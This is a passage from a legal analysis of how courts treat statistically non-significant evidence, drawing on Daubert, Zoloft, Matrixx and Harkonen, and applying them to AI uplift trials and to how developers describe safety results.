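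Kaye and Stern point out that two and three standard deviations correspond to p-values of about 5% and 0.3%, so "two or three standard deviations" is loose even as a rule of thumb. Lower courts have disagreed about whether two is a minimum. In *Palmer v. Shultz* (1987), a suit by women in the Foreign Service, the D.C. Circuit required 1.96 standard deviations, the two-sided 5% level, before statistics alone could support an inference of discrimination. A year later, four Supreme Court justices wrote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* that the Court had never made any particular number decisive. In *Kadas v. MCI Systemhouse* (2001), the Seventh Circuit called the 5% test arbitrary, reasoning that courts hear eyewitnesses who may well be mistaken without requiring them to pass an equivalent test.

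Courts also disagree about whether statistical significance is enough. Kaye and Stern contrast two rulings. In 1991, the Second Circuit discounted a significant gap in promotion test results because it was small. In 2014, the First Circuit ruled that a plaintiff alleging a discriminatory employment practice need not show that a significant gap is also large.

However, a litigant can't pick only the most favorable numbers. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner wanted the Fourth Circuit to focus on the grand jury of 1977, the year he was indicted. The court refused because *Castaneda* requires underrepresentation "over a significant period of time".

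The Supreme Court's rule of thumb was meant for large samples, so it fits most uplift trials poorly. Active Site's cell culture result is about 1.7 standard deviations from no difference. The trial's main outcome had only nine successes, too few for the method to be reliable.

### The Bendectin cases

Uplift is a claim about causation, so lawsuits over drugs and chemicals are a closer comparison than discrimination cases. The leading cases concern Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. By the time the litigation reached the Supreme Court, more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients had examined the drug, and none had found that it caused birth defects. Experts for the families who sued relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical similarity to harmful substances, and new analyses of the published data.

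In *Brock v. Merrell Dow* (1989), the Fifth Circuit threw out a jury verdict for the family of a girl with a limb defect because the family had no statistically significant evidence from epidemiology, the study of disease in human populations. It left open the possibility that later plaintiffs could win if new, significant studies appeared. The court also thought that a confidence interval accounted for biased recall, as when mothers of affected children remember their medicines better than other mothers do. Kaye and Stern call this plainly wrong, since an interval accounts only for random error.

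The Third Circuit took a different approach in *DeLuca v. Merrell Dow* (1990). According to Munson's case summary, *DeLuca by DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, the DeLucas' expert, Alan Done, used the same epidemiological data as other experts but did not emphasize statistical significance. He instead reported relative risks and their confidence intervals, following the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. The trial judge excluded his testimony, but the appeals court treated the 5% significance level as a choice about which errors the legal system should tolerate, and told the judge to hold a hearing on whether Done's method was reliable.

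That victory was limited, because the trial judge excluded Done again and the Third Circuit upheld the result in *DeLuca by DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals Inc* (1993) with one word, "affirmed". Lawyers who cite *DeLuca* as approval of Rothman's method therefore overstate it. A trial judge made this point in 2015, according to *Court Excludes Expert's Opinion as Unreliable for Failure to Properly Consider Statistical Significance*, a note by Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that represents companies.

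*Brock* concerned whether the evidence was sufficient to support a verdict, and *DeLuca* concerned whether the jury could hear it, so the two are not quite direct opposites. But a family with a positive, non-significant result would have lost under *Brock* however carefully its expert had analyzed the data, while under *DeLuca* it had a chance to defend the analysis.

### *Daubert*, *Joiner* and Rule 702

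In *Daubert* (1993), another Bendectin case, the lower courts had excluded the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. Rothman and four other epidemiologists filed a brief supporting the families and arguing against a significance requirement. The Supreme Court did not decide whether significance was required. It held that general acceptance was only one consideration and that judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable. They should ask whether the theory is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, what the method's error rate is and whether standards control its use. The error rate is the consideration closest to statistical significance, but the Court set no maximum.

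The families lost anyway when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the same judges' manual as Kaye and Stern's guide, the court was troubled that the experts had done their research for the lawsuit and that nobody had peer-reviewed it. The court regarded research done independently of litigation as better evidence of sound method.

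A judge can reject weak studies without a rule requiring statistical significance, as in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, chemicals once common in electrical equipment. His experts cited infant mice that had developed a different cancer, and four studies of people. Two of those four found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and one found a significant link among people who had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony because of the "analytical gap" between the studies and the experts' conclusion.

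Justice Stevens objected that the majority had examined the studies one at a time, although the experts had relied on all of them together. Courts have disagreed ever since about whether weak pieces of evidence can together support a reliable expert opinion.

The Supreme Court later approved amendments that wrote the *Daubert* test into Rule 702, and the latest took effect in December 2023. The party offering an expert must now show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* explains that the drafters wanted to correct judges who had left flaws in reliability for the jury to weigh. They also wanted judges to exclude opinions that go further than the method supports.

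The judge applies this preponderance test to whether the opinion is reliable, not whether it is true, and so can admit opposing experts if both used sound methods. An expert might therefore satisfy the rule by testifying that a trial's results make uplift somewhat more likely, but might fail it by testifying that the same results prove uplift.

A significant result does not guarantee that a court will admit an expert's testimony either. In *Taylor v. Bristol Myers Squibb* (2024), patients blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure. Their expert relied on a randomized trial of more than 16,000 people, in which 3.5% of those on the drug went to hospital with heart failure, versus 2.8% of those on a placebo. That difference was statistically significant, but the Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion of his testimony because he had ignored contrary studies without good reason. In *Engilis v. Monsanto*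 (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favor of admitting expert testimony. It upheld the exclusion of a doctor who had blamed a man's cancer on a weedkiller without reliably ruling out obesity as the cause.

### *Milward* and *Zoloft*

The First Circuit came close to Justice Stevens's view in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011). Brian Milward had worked with products containing benzene and developed a rare leukemia. His expert didn't claim that any one kind of evidence was enough by itself, but argued that benzene was the best explanation for all of it combined. The trial judge found each kind inadequate and excluded the expert's testimony. The First Circuit reversed, holding that the judge should have considered the evidence as a whole. It noted that the disease was so rare that it would be "very difficult" to do a study with statistically significant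 results.

Milward still lost, because he also had to prove that benzene had caused his own illness, and in 2016 the First Circuit upheld the exclusion of his expert on that point.

Judge Roth's Third Circuit opinion in *In Re: Zoloft* (2017) is the fullest discussion of statistical significance by an appeals court. Pfizer faced 315 claims that its antidepressant Zoloft caused heart defects in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. The plaintiffs' main expert, the statistician Nicholas Jewell, at first had several significant results.

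| Evidence | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Three studies with significant links to heart defects | They used overlapping groups of Danish patients, so they did not confirm one another. A larger study that included almost all of their data did not find the same link. |
| A 2007 study with a significant link to one type of defect | Someone found a transcription error, and the corrected result was not significant. |
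| A 2015 study with a significant link to the same type of defect | Jewell and others could not reproduce the result, and he lost confidence in it. |
| Trends across non-significant results | Jewell did not apply his methods consistently. He also rejected combined analyses that he had relied on in a case about Prozac. |

The trial judge excluded Jewell's testimony, and the plaintiffs accepted that they could not win without it. On appeal, they argued that the judge had wrongly required repeated, significant findings. The Third Circuit wrote that it would "decline to state a bright-line rule". A drug can cause harm even if no study shows a significant link, perhaps because the studies had too little power. A significant link can also come from bias. But the court wrote that significance "remains an important metric" for separating real associations from chance.

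The court upheld Jewell's exclusion because the judge had not made significance a legal requirement. She had found that specialists in birth defects generally look for repeated significant results, and that Jewell had applied his other methods unreliably. The difference between a legal requirement and a field's usual practice matters for uplift, because uplift researchers have no such settled practice. Some would accept a new causal claim about AI only at the 0.005 level, while others worry more about missing real uplift.

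Much of the commentary on the ruling comes from the defense side. *A Victory for Reliable Scientific Opinion in the Third Circuit*, by Troutman, a law firm that defends companies, stresses Jewell's failure to explain why a "presumably better-powered study" had found nothing significant. Schachtman Law's *Zoloft MDL Relieves Matrixx Depression*, by the defense lawyer Nathan Schachtman, focuses on the trial judge's answer to plaintiffs who had cited *Matrixx*, a Supreme Court securities case. She answered that she had not applied a bright-line rule. Plaintiffs' lawyers can fairly cite the Third Circuit's ruling to argue that a non-significant study is not automatically worthless.

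### The argument over the cutoff

One reason to require significance is that a useless model can appear to help by chance. It has about an even chance of producing a positive estimate on any one task. If a trial measured five independent tasks and any positive estimate counted as evidence, an advocate would find at least one about 97% of the time. Requiring the estimate to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level would reduce that to about 12%.

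Selective reporting makes this worse. Kaye and Stern note that studies without significant findings often go unpublished, and that a researcher who tests enough outcomes will find something significant by chance. A fixed cutoff gives a judge who is not a statistician at least some protection against hired experts. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), a business group, filed a brief supporting Pfizer's position in *Zoloft*. According to ATRA's *‘Highly Unusual’ Rehearing of Louisiana Case Raises Judicial Independence Concerns*, a page that lists its briefs, the group argued that even a significant association is not enough when most other studies find none, and that experts should not create associations by reanalyzing other people's data.

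A significance cutoff does not by itself stop selective reporting, and may encourage it by giving researchers a target. Registering outcomes in advance is a better remedy. Courts also have some freedom over how to treat multiple tests. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), an expert had found significant results in three of five overlapping groups of older workers. The Third Circuit held that *Daubert* did not require the expert to use one particular, conservative correction for multiple tests.

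The main objection to a cutoff is that it throws away information. The invented trial from the first section had 15 successes in 100 against 10 in 100, with a p-value of about 0.29. If four separate trials each had that result, a judge who required significance would exclude them all. Combined, they would show 60 successes in 400 against 40 in 400, with a p-value of about 0.03. Statisticians combine studies through meta-analysis. In litigation over the painkillers Bextra and Celebrex, a federal judge admitted a meta-analysis of all the available randomized trials, published and unpublished.

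A significance cutoff also exaggerates effects when trials are small. With 10 successes in the control group, the invented trial would need 20 in the model group to reach the 5% level. A court that heard only about significant results of this kind would hear that the model had at least doubled people's chances of success, even if the true risk ratio were 1.5.

The American Statistical Association addressed these problems in a 2016 statement. As Kaye and Stern summarize it, a p-value can indicate how poorly the data fit a statistical model, but researchers should also report the size of the effect. The statement also says that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or business decision only on whether a result is significant, and that a p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence by itself. If a trial has a p-value near 0.05 and the true effect is the same size as the one it measured, an identical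 second trial has only about an even chance of producing a significant result.

Some statisticians want to go further. In 2019, hundreds of scientists endorsed an article in *Nature* that called on researchers to stop using p-values to sort results into two classes, and an editorial in one of the association's journals proposed dropping the phrase "statistically significant". That proposal was not the association's policy. A task force appointed by the association's president later concluded that significance tests, properly used, make conclusions more rigorous, so an expert who told a court that statisticians had abandoned significance would be wrong.

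Kaye and Stern's advice lies between these positions. They treat significance levels as guidelines and suggest that courts look at the size of an effect and its confidence interval. They would not reject a trial just because it is small, since a small sample can produce a significant result. But they warn that a small trial's assumptions are harder to check and its intervals are usually wide. Their advice is influential but not binding. In *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* (Schachtman Law), Schachtman complains that the manual's new edition still contains errors about intervals.

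I think the better argument is against a fixed cutoff, provided that experts have to account for all the relevant results.

### An expert with a positive but non-significant trial

Suppose a plaintiff in federal court offers an expert who relies on Active Site's cell culture result. The risk ratio among everyone randomized was 1.25, which narrowly missed significance. The trial would be hard to attack as unreliable, since it was preregistered and randomized and was not conducted for a lawsuit.

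The expert would have more trouble with the rest of the evidence. An opinion based on cell culture alone would invite the objection that succeeded in *Taylor*, because the same trial's main outcome had a risk ratio below 1. The expert would be safer relying on the pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task, which draws on all five tasks and favors uplift. The defense would reply that the researchers devised that analysis after seeing the main result. But the researchers were not working for either side and included the unfavorable tasks, so their analysis is less open to attack than Jewell's.

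The weakest part of an uplift expert's argument is probably the step from harmless tasks to serious harm. The National Academies' chapter describes two cases that show what a judge might want. In *Lust v. Merrell Dow* (1996), an expert reasoned that because a fertility drug caused some birth defects, it had caused a different one. The Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of his testimony. In *Kennedy v. Collagen* (1998), no study linked a collagen treatment to lupus, but the expert could show that the treatment made the body produce antibodies typical of lupus, and the same court held that he could testify. An uplift expert would need evidence that the help participants received would also be useful in the harmful task, for example help working out why an experiment had failed. The expert would also have to explain why results from mid-2025 models apply to the model in the lawsuit.

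The answer might still depend on where the plaintiff sued. *Brock* would be a serious obstacle in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, although the plaintiff could argue that it concerned a drug researchers had already studied in huge numbers of people. In the Third Circuit, the expert would have to explain why the trial lacked power and address contrary results openly. The First Circuit would probably be the most receptive, especially if the plaintiff also presented written tests and chat transcripts. Success in the hardest laboratory tasks was rare, as Milward's leukemia was, but the comparison is limited because a developer can pay for a larger trial or choose an easier task, while researchers can't make a disease more common.

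The San Francisco suits are in state court, so Rule 702 does not govern them. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges also exclude speculative expert opinions, but they apply no fixed significance level. Judges, not juries, decide claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Some federal courts relax the *Daubert* test when there is no jury to protect, though the Third Circuit has doubted that they should. A California judge who took the relaxed approach could admit the uplift trial, hear both sides' experts and then decide how much weight a non-significant estimate deserved.

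## What did Matrixx v. Siracusano decide, and what does it mean for claims about uplift?

A company can break the law by how it describes weak evidence, even if nobody proves that its product does harm. In the leading case, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that investors could sue a drug company for concealing reports of harm that were not statistically significant.

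### The reports about Zicam

About 70% of Matrixx's sales came from Zicam Cold Remedy, a nasal spray and gel containing a zinc compound. The Court took its facts from the investors' complaint and assumed they were true.

In 1999, a doctor told Matrixx that several of his patients had lost their sense of smell, and warned that earlier studies had found problems with putting zinc in the nose. In 2002, a researcher at the University of Colorado sent the company summaries of such studies. By September 2003, her colleague Bruce Jafek had seen ten Zicam users with the same loss. When the two planned to present their findings at a medical conference, Matrixx told Jafek that he could not use its products' names, and he removed them from the presentation.

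The company then told investors to expect revenue growth of more than 50%, and later 80%. In a filing that November it warned that product liability claims could hurt the business, but it didn't mention that two people had already sued. On January 30, 2004, a news report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking into complaints sent the share price from $13.55 to $11.97.

Matrixx replied with a press release calling the alleged link "completely unfounded and misleading". It cited two randomized, placebo-controlled trials in which nobody had reported losing their sense of smell and there was "no statistically significant difference" in adverse events overall. Its share price recovered to $13.40 the next day, then fell to $9.94 when a television program covered Jafek's findings. Two weeks later Matrixx disclosed that a panel of scientists it had convened thought the evidence was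 insufficient to say whether the ingredient affects smell.

The release's statements about the trials may well have been true, but a trial with no cases cannot exclude a rare harm. If none of 200 people using the gel in a trial had lost their sense of smell, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, using a one-sided 95% limit. One injury per thousand sales would have meant thousands of injuries, because Matrixx had sold millions of Zicam products by 2003, according to *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, a law journal article on the case (Brecher, 2012).

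### The rule that the Court rejected

The investors sued under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. It forbids false statements of material fact, and omissions of material fact that make a company's other statements misleading. Matrixx asked for a bright-line rule that reports of harm can be material only if there are enough of them to show a statistically significant risk. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. Brecher notes that three other appeals courts had used statistical significance as the test.

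Justice Sotomayor's opinion for the Supreme Court applied the definition of materiality from *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that denied merger talks while it was holding them. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information", where "significantly" has its everyday meaning. The defendants in *Basic* had also wanted a bright-line rule, under which talks became material only once the companies had agreed in principle. The Court refused because any rule that makes one fact decisive will include too much or too little.

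Matrixx assumed that statistical significance is the only reliable sign of causation. Justice Sotomayor answered that doctors also consider timing, biological plausibility and consistency between sources. Statistically significant data may not exist for a rare harm, and it may be unethical to run the trial that would produce them. The FDA requires some warnings on drug labels before anyone has proved causation. In 2009 it sent Matrixx a warning letter about Zicam that cited 130 reports, the scarcity of similar reports for other nasal cold remedies, and published research on zinc, but no significance test. The Court reasoned that if doctors and regulators act on such evidence, investors sometimes would too.

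Matrixx had warned that companies would bury investors in trivial reports, an argument that *The Significance of It All* (Innes-Gawn, 2011) sets out in detail. The Court accepted part of this argument. The FDA logged nearly 500,000 adverse event reports in 2009, and a report alone does not show what caused the event. Investors must therefore show "something more", which can come from the "source, content, and context" of the reports. Here, specialists had made the reports, earlier research suggested a biological mechanism, and the product was the company's main source of revenue.

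Brecher fairly objects that "something more" is too vague to tell companies what to disclose. But the Court also stressed that Rule 10b-5 creates no general duty to disclose material facts, so companies can limit what they must reveal by limiting what they say. Matrixx would have had less to correct if it had not called the link unfounded.

The bright-line rule would also have been hard to apply. David Kaye points out in Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* (2011) that calculating a p-value for case reports requires an expected number of cases to compare them with. That number could come from the whole population, people with colds, or users of other nasal sprays, and each choice might give a different answer. A plaintiff could therefore satisfy the rule by hiring a statistician to find a comparison that made the result significant.

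### Intent

The investors also had to allege scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Under a 1995 statute, the facts in the complaint must make an inference of scienter at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Matrixx's explanation was that it had thought there were too few reports to mean anything.

The Court held that the investors had adequately alleged scienter. According to the complaint, Matrixx had hired a consultant, asked the Colorado researcher to join animal studies, convened its panel and kept Zicam's name out of Jafek's presentation. (Innes-Gawn suggests that Matrixx might have kept the name out only to protect its trademark.) Most important, the press release implied that studies had ruled out the link, although Matrixx had never run a study of it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that deliberate recklessness is enough for scienter.

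Matrixx's precautions helped the investors' case because they suggested that the company took the reports seriously while publicly dismissing them. An AI developer could face the same argument if it quietly commissions a second uplift trial or adds safeguards after telling the public there is nothing to worry about. Without that statement, the precautions would do the developer little harm.

### What the case left open

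The ruling came at the pleading stage, when a judge asks only whether a complaint would state a valid claim if the facts it alleges were true. The Court decided what investors might find important, which is much easier to show than causation. It did not find that Zicam causes loss of smell or that Matrixx had committed fraud.

The Court also declined to define reliable evidence of causation, but it remarked that courts "frequently permit" experts to testify about causation without statistically significant evidence, and cited three appeals court decisions. This remark is dicta, meaning that it was not necessary to the decision and does not bind later courts.

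Kaye's Bloomberg Law article urges courts to read the Court's remarks in Matrixx narrowly. Case reports are anecdotes in which one event follows another. Even a significant number of them shows only an association, which some other factor might explain. Investors may reasonably care about such reports, but Kaye does not think courts should accept them as proof of causation.

*The Matrixx Motion in U.S. v. Harkonen* (Schachtman, 2012) criticizes the Court's three examples. In two of them, doctors had diagnosed a single patient by ruling out other causes, which involves no significance test. In the third, the experts had at least one study with a statistically significant result. The article also describes two August 2012 rulings in which trial judges relied on *Matrixx* when they let plaintiffs' experts testify. One case concerned suicides among people taking the anti-smoking drug Chantix,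 and the other, *Cheek v. Wyeth*, concerned the diet drug fenfluramine.

Schachtman usually argues for defendants, but he is right that *Matrixx* did not interpret Rule 702. The Court wrote that it need not consider whether judges had properly admitted the expert testimony in the cases it gave as examples. The judge in *Cheek* may still have been right that an expert can sometimes do without statistical evidence, but *Matrixx* is weak authority for that view. The case is little help to someone who has to prove in court that a model gave uplift.

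### The government's brief and the economists' brief

Much of the Court's reasoning came from an amicus brief (a submission from a non-party) filed by the U.S. government. According to Hamilton (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that news of a possible link between a drug and a harm can change how consumers and regulators behave, which can move the share price. This argument applies whether or not the drug causes the harm.

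The brief's statistics were weaker. Schachtman quotes its example of a study in which people on a drug become paralyzed three times as often as others, with a p-value of 0.06. The government took this to mean a "94% likelihood" that the association would not have occurred randomly. The plaintiff in *Giles v. Wyeth* made the same mistake. The example would have worked without that claim, since any investor would want to know about a possible tripling of paralysis.

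The economists Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak made a similar mistake in a brief supporting the investors. They wrote that a p-value of 9% means 10-to-1 odds that a harm is real. Kaye gives a counterexample in which someone draws a coin at random from a bag of 100. One coin has tails on both sides, and the other 99 land tails 30% of the time. If the drawn coin lands tails twice, the p-value for the hypothesis that it is one of the 99 is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But the two-tailed coin is so rare that the odds are still about nine to one against having drawn it.

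In *“Statistical Significance” and the US Supreme Court* (2011), Ziliak and McCloskey acknowledge that the opinion did not quote their brief, but say that their work influenced other briefs, including the government's. They say the Court ruled on what is necessary for "proving adverse effects", which overstates a decision about what investors must allege.

### *United States v. Harkonen*

A federal jury in California convicted Scott Harkonen, the chief executive of the drug company InterMune, of wire fraud in 2009. He had exaggerated a possible benefit, whereas Matrixx had played down a possible harm.

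InterMune tested its drug Actimmune on people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013), the p-value for the trial's primary endpoint, survival without worsening lung function, was 0.52. None of the ten secondary endpoints reached significance either. The most promising was overall survival, ranked seventh, with 40% fewer deaths and a p-value of 0.084. The plan also listed eight exploratory endpoints, bringing the total to 19. If 19 endpoints are independent, a drug with no effect has about a 62% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

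The company's chief statistician then looked at survival among patients with better lung function. Harkonen asked him to divide the patients in other ways, and the third attempt combined those with mild and moderate disease. In that group, 6 of 126 patients on the drug had died, compared with 21 of 128 on the placebo (p = 0.004). Among patients with severe disease, the death rate was higher on the drug than on the placebo.

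InterMune announced data "Demonstrating Survival Benefit" in the headline of its press release, and the line below read "Reduces Mortality by 70%". The company acknowledged in the release that the primary endpoint had not reached statistical significance, but it did not disclose that the secondary endpoints had also failed or that it had chosen the 70% analysis after seeing the data. Harkonen had kept the company's clinical and statistical staff from reviewing a complete draft.

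The jury acquitted Harkonen of misbranding the drug. On the fraud count, the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), a short ruling that is not binding precedent, upheld the conviction. The court held that a misleading statement can be fraudulent without being "literally false". Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013), a commentary by Patti Zettler, notes that a follow-up trial in patients with mild to moderate disease found no benefit, but the prosecution had to prove that Harkonen knowingly misled people about the first trial, not that the drug was useless.

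Harkonen asked for a new trial because of the government's *Matrixx* brief, which had said that a non-significant doubling of a cancer cure rate could generate "meaningful interest". Schachtman, who co-wrote a brief supporting Harkonen, thinks it unfair for the government to prosecute him over his interpretation of a trial while playing down significance in *Matrixx*. The Ninth Circuit replied that the case was about how Harkonen had presented his analyses, not about his scientific methods. InterMune's former senior director of biostatistics had testified that analyses chosen after the fact are "good science" when they suggest ideas for later study, but that he "winced" at how conclusive the press release made them sound. The court's reply seems sufficient, since a result can deserve interest without demonstrating anything.

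Some scientists feared the conviction would make honest disagreement a crime. Zettler thinks they have little to worry about, because the evidence of intent was unusually strong. Harkonen had said he would "cut that data and slice it" until he got the results he wanted. The release was mainly about the company's prospects, and it forecast peak sales of $400 million to $500 million a year. In a comment on her article, Schachtman replied that many judges would let an expert testify to a conclusion based on much weaker evidence. Two prominent statisticians also supported Harkonen, but only after the verdict, and the appeals court would not overturn it on evidence the jury had never heard.

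President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021 (McConnell, 2023). When Harkonen then tried to make InterMune cover his legal costs, a Delaware court ruled that the pardon "does not erase the conviction" (Kim, 2023, *Del. Judge Says InterMune Doesn't Have To Indemnify Ex-CEO*).

### A developer that reports "no significant uplift"

Suppose an AI developer runs its own trial, gets the same results as Active Site's laboratory trial and announces that it found "no significant uplift". The announcement omits that the interval for the main result extends to a 2.6-fold increase, that a later pooled analysis favors uplift, and that biologists had warned the developer that the model could help people in ways the trial did not test.

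The sentence is true if "significant" means statistically significant. Most investors would probably take it to mean that any uplift is too small to matter, and the developer doesn't know whether that is true. Matrixx's press release had a similar weakness, because it treated trials that could not exclude a rare harm as settling the question.

The missing interval is the most serious omission, because a reader who saw it would know that the trial had not ruled out a doubling of novices' success. The pooled estimate matters less because it was not part of the original plan. How much the warnings matter would depend on their source, content and context. One reviewer's general unease would be like a single adverse event report. Several independent specialists who had read the participants' chat logs and identified particular kinds of help would be more like the Colorado researchers.

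Investors would still have to show that uplift matters to the business. Zicam's buyers could easily switch to another cold remedy, but few customers choose an AI model by how much it might help a novice in a laboratory. Uplift is more likely to cost the developer money through delayed releases, stronger safeguards, penalties or lawsuits. If the developer's own safety framework requires expensive safeguards unless it can rule out a doubling, the upper limit of 2.62 is itself commercially important. Under *Basic*, courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against the size of its consequences, so even a small chance of a disaster that would ruin the company could be material.

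Intent would often be the hardest part to prove. An executive who misunderstood the statistics was careless but did not commit fraud. One who had the interval removed from a draft would be in much more trouble, as Harkonen was for keeping his statisticians away from the release.

Adding "we believe" would not necessarily protect the company. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits facts about what the speaker knew or how it had investigated. But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the Second Circuit rejected a suit against a drug company that had not told investors about the FDA's concerns over its trial design, partly because sophisticated investors would expect the company and the FDA to discuss such concerns.

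### Accurate wording

The table considers some ways to describe results like Active Site's.

| Wording | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|
| "The trial showed that our models give no uplift" | No, because the interval extends to a 2.6-fold increase |
| "The trial found no evidence of uplift" | No, because the cell culture and pooled results are some evidence of it |
| "The trial found no significant uplift" | Only in the statistical sense, which many readers will miss |
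| "The difference in the main result was not statistically significant" | Yes, but it leaves out how much uplift remains possible |

A fuller statement would be: "Four of 77 novices with our models and five of 76 without them completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase in a novice's chance of success, so the trial does not show whether the models give uplift."

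The company should also state which models it tested, whether their safeguards were on, and the results for the other planned endpoints. It should label any analysis it chose after seeing the results. If it knows of specific, credible warnings about kinds of help the trial did not test, it should mention them. It could say that any absolute gain was probably small, as long as it also gave the relative figure.

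The same care applies to claims that a model does give uplift. In Active Site's trial, the cell culture result was significant only among people who followed the trial as designed. If a company selling biosecurity services announced that this result "demonstrated" uplift, without mentioning the main outcome, it would be repeating Harkonen's mistake.

### Securities fraud and other bans on misleading statements

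Besides a misleading statement and intent, investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must prove that they bought or sold a security, relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The rule covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones. Buyers of listed shares can often use a presumption, also from *Basic*, that the market price reflected the statement, whereas investors in a private developer would usually have to show that they relied on it themselves. Members of the public who are merely afraid of the model can't sue under the rule.

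To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show intent to defraud beyond a reasonable doubt, but they need not show that anyone lost money. In Harkonen's case, the trial judge said that "we can't even figure out who is a victim".

California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53's ban on misleading statements without showing that anyone bought shares, relied on the statement or suffered a loss. The Act doesn't say to whom a statement must be material. A court might borrow the test from *Basic* and replace the reasonable investor with a regulator or an ordinary member of the public. Either would care about a possible tripling of novices' success even if it had no effect on the share price.

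The state-of-mind standard is also different under California's SB 53, because good faith protects a company only if its statement was reasonable too. A developer that honestly but carelessly described an imprecise null result as proof of safety would probably have a defense to a securities fraud claim but could still face a penalty under SB 53.

Staying silent is also safer under securities law than under SB 53. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that *Matrixx* applied, which covers false statements and half-truths. Under SB 53's publication rules, a developer that relied on an uplift trial in its risk assessment would find it hard to avoid describing the result.

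## How do precautionary standards treat a risk that trials have not ruled out?

A precautionary standard allows or requires protective action before anyone has shown that harm is more likely than not. An imprecise trial can support action under such a standard because its confidence interval still includes a large uplift. But people use "precaution" for several rules, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the precautionary principle.

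### Three rules about uncertainty

The mildest precautionary rule is that uncertainty does not bar action. Governments adopted a version at a 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro, agreeing that a "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A regulator who follows this rule can act even if a trial's interval extends below 1, but still needs some evidence of uplift.

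Under a stronger rule, uncertainty justifies action. If the upper end of the interval is above the margin and the possible harm is grave, the regulator may act without evidence that uplift is likely.

The strictest rule requires the developer to show that the model is safe before releasing it, which means the upper end of the interval must fall below the margin. If nobody has run a trial, the model cannot be released. A regulator who had to cite an uncertain result before acting would be unable to act in that case.

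The table applies each rule to the main result of Active Site's laboratory trial, a risk ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. It assumes a margin of 2.

| Rule | What matters in the interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty does not bar action | The lower end need not be above 1 | The regulator may act, but needs other evidence of uplift |
| Uncertainty justifies action | The upper end is above the margin | The regulator may act on this result |
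| The developer must show safety first | The upper end must be below the margin | The developer has not met its burden |

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, most experts do not think the precautionary principle by itself requires bans or reverses the burden of proof. Legislatures do reverse it for particular products. In the EU, consumers must usually show that a product on the market is dangerous, but EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions.

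### *Reserve Mining*

In 1955 the Reserve Mining Company began processing iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushing the waste into Lake Superior. By the 1970s it was discharging about 67,000 tons a day. The U.S. government sued in 1972, and a year later the plaintiffs argued that the waste was putting fibers much like asbestos into the air of Silver Bay and the drinking water of Duluth.

Workers who inhaled asbestos died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate. But nobody knew whether swallowing the fibers did any harm, or how many fibers local people had taken in. Asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop, so the lack of proven harm to date was weak evidence of safety. After a trial with more than 100 witnesses, the judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges immediately, which would have closed it.

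The Eighth Circuit's decision on appeal, *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), depended partly on a null result. The trial judge had ordered a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, with Houston residents as the control group. The Duluth tissue was virtually free of the fibers. Before the study, the plaintiffs' main medical expert had said that if it found no appreciable quantity of fibers, he would risk a professional opinion that there had been no danger so far. Afterward, the plaintiffs argued that the samples were so tiny that the researchers could have missed the fibers.

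The court held that the study could not show the water was safe, but it gave the negative result some weight in judging how likely harm was. It also treated the result as strong evidence that there was no emergency. A court could treat an imprecise null result from an uplift trial the same way, as a reason for a milder remedy but not as proof of safety.

The judges accepted that harm was not more likely than not, but still upheld an injunction because the fibers raised a "reasonable medical concern" and the laws at issue included a federal statute against pollution "endangering" health. They relied heavily on Arnold Brown, an expert the trial judge had appointed. Brown testified that as a scientist he could not predict any cancers, but that as a doctor he thought the fibers should not be in the water.

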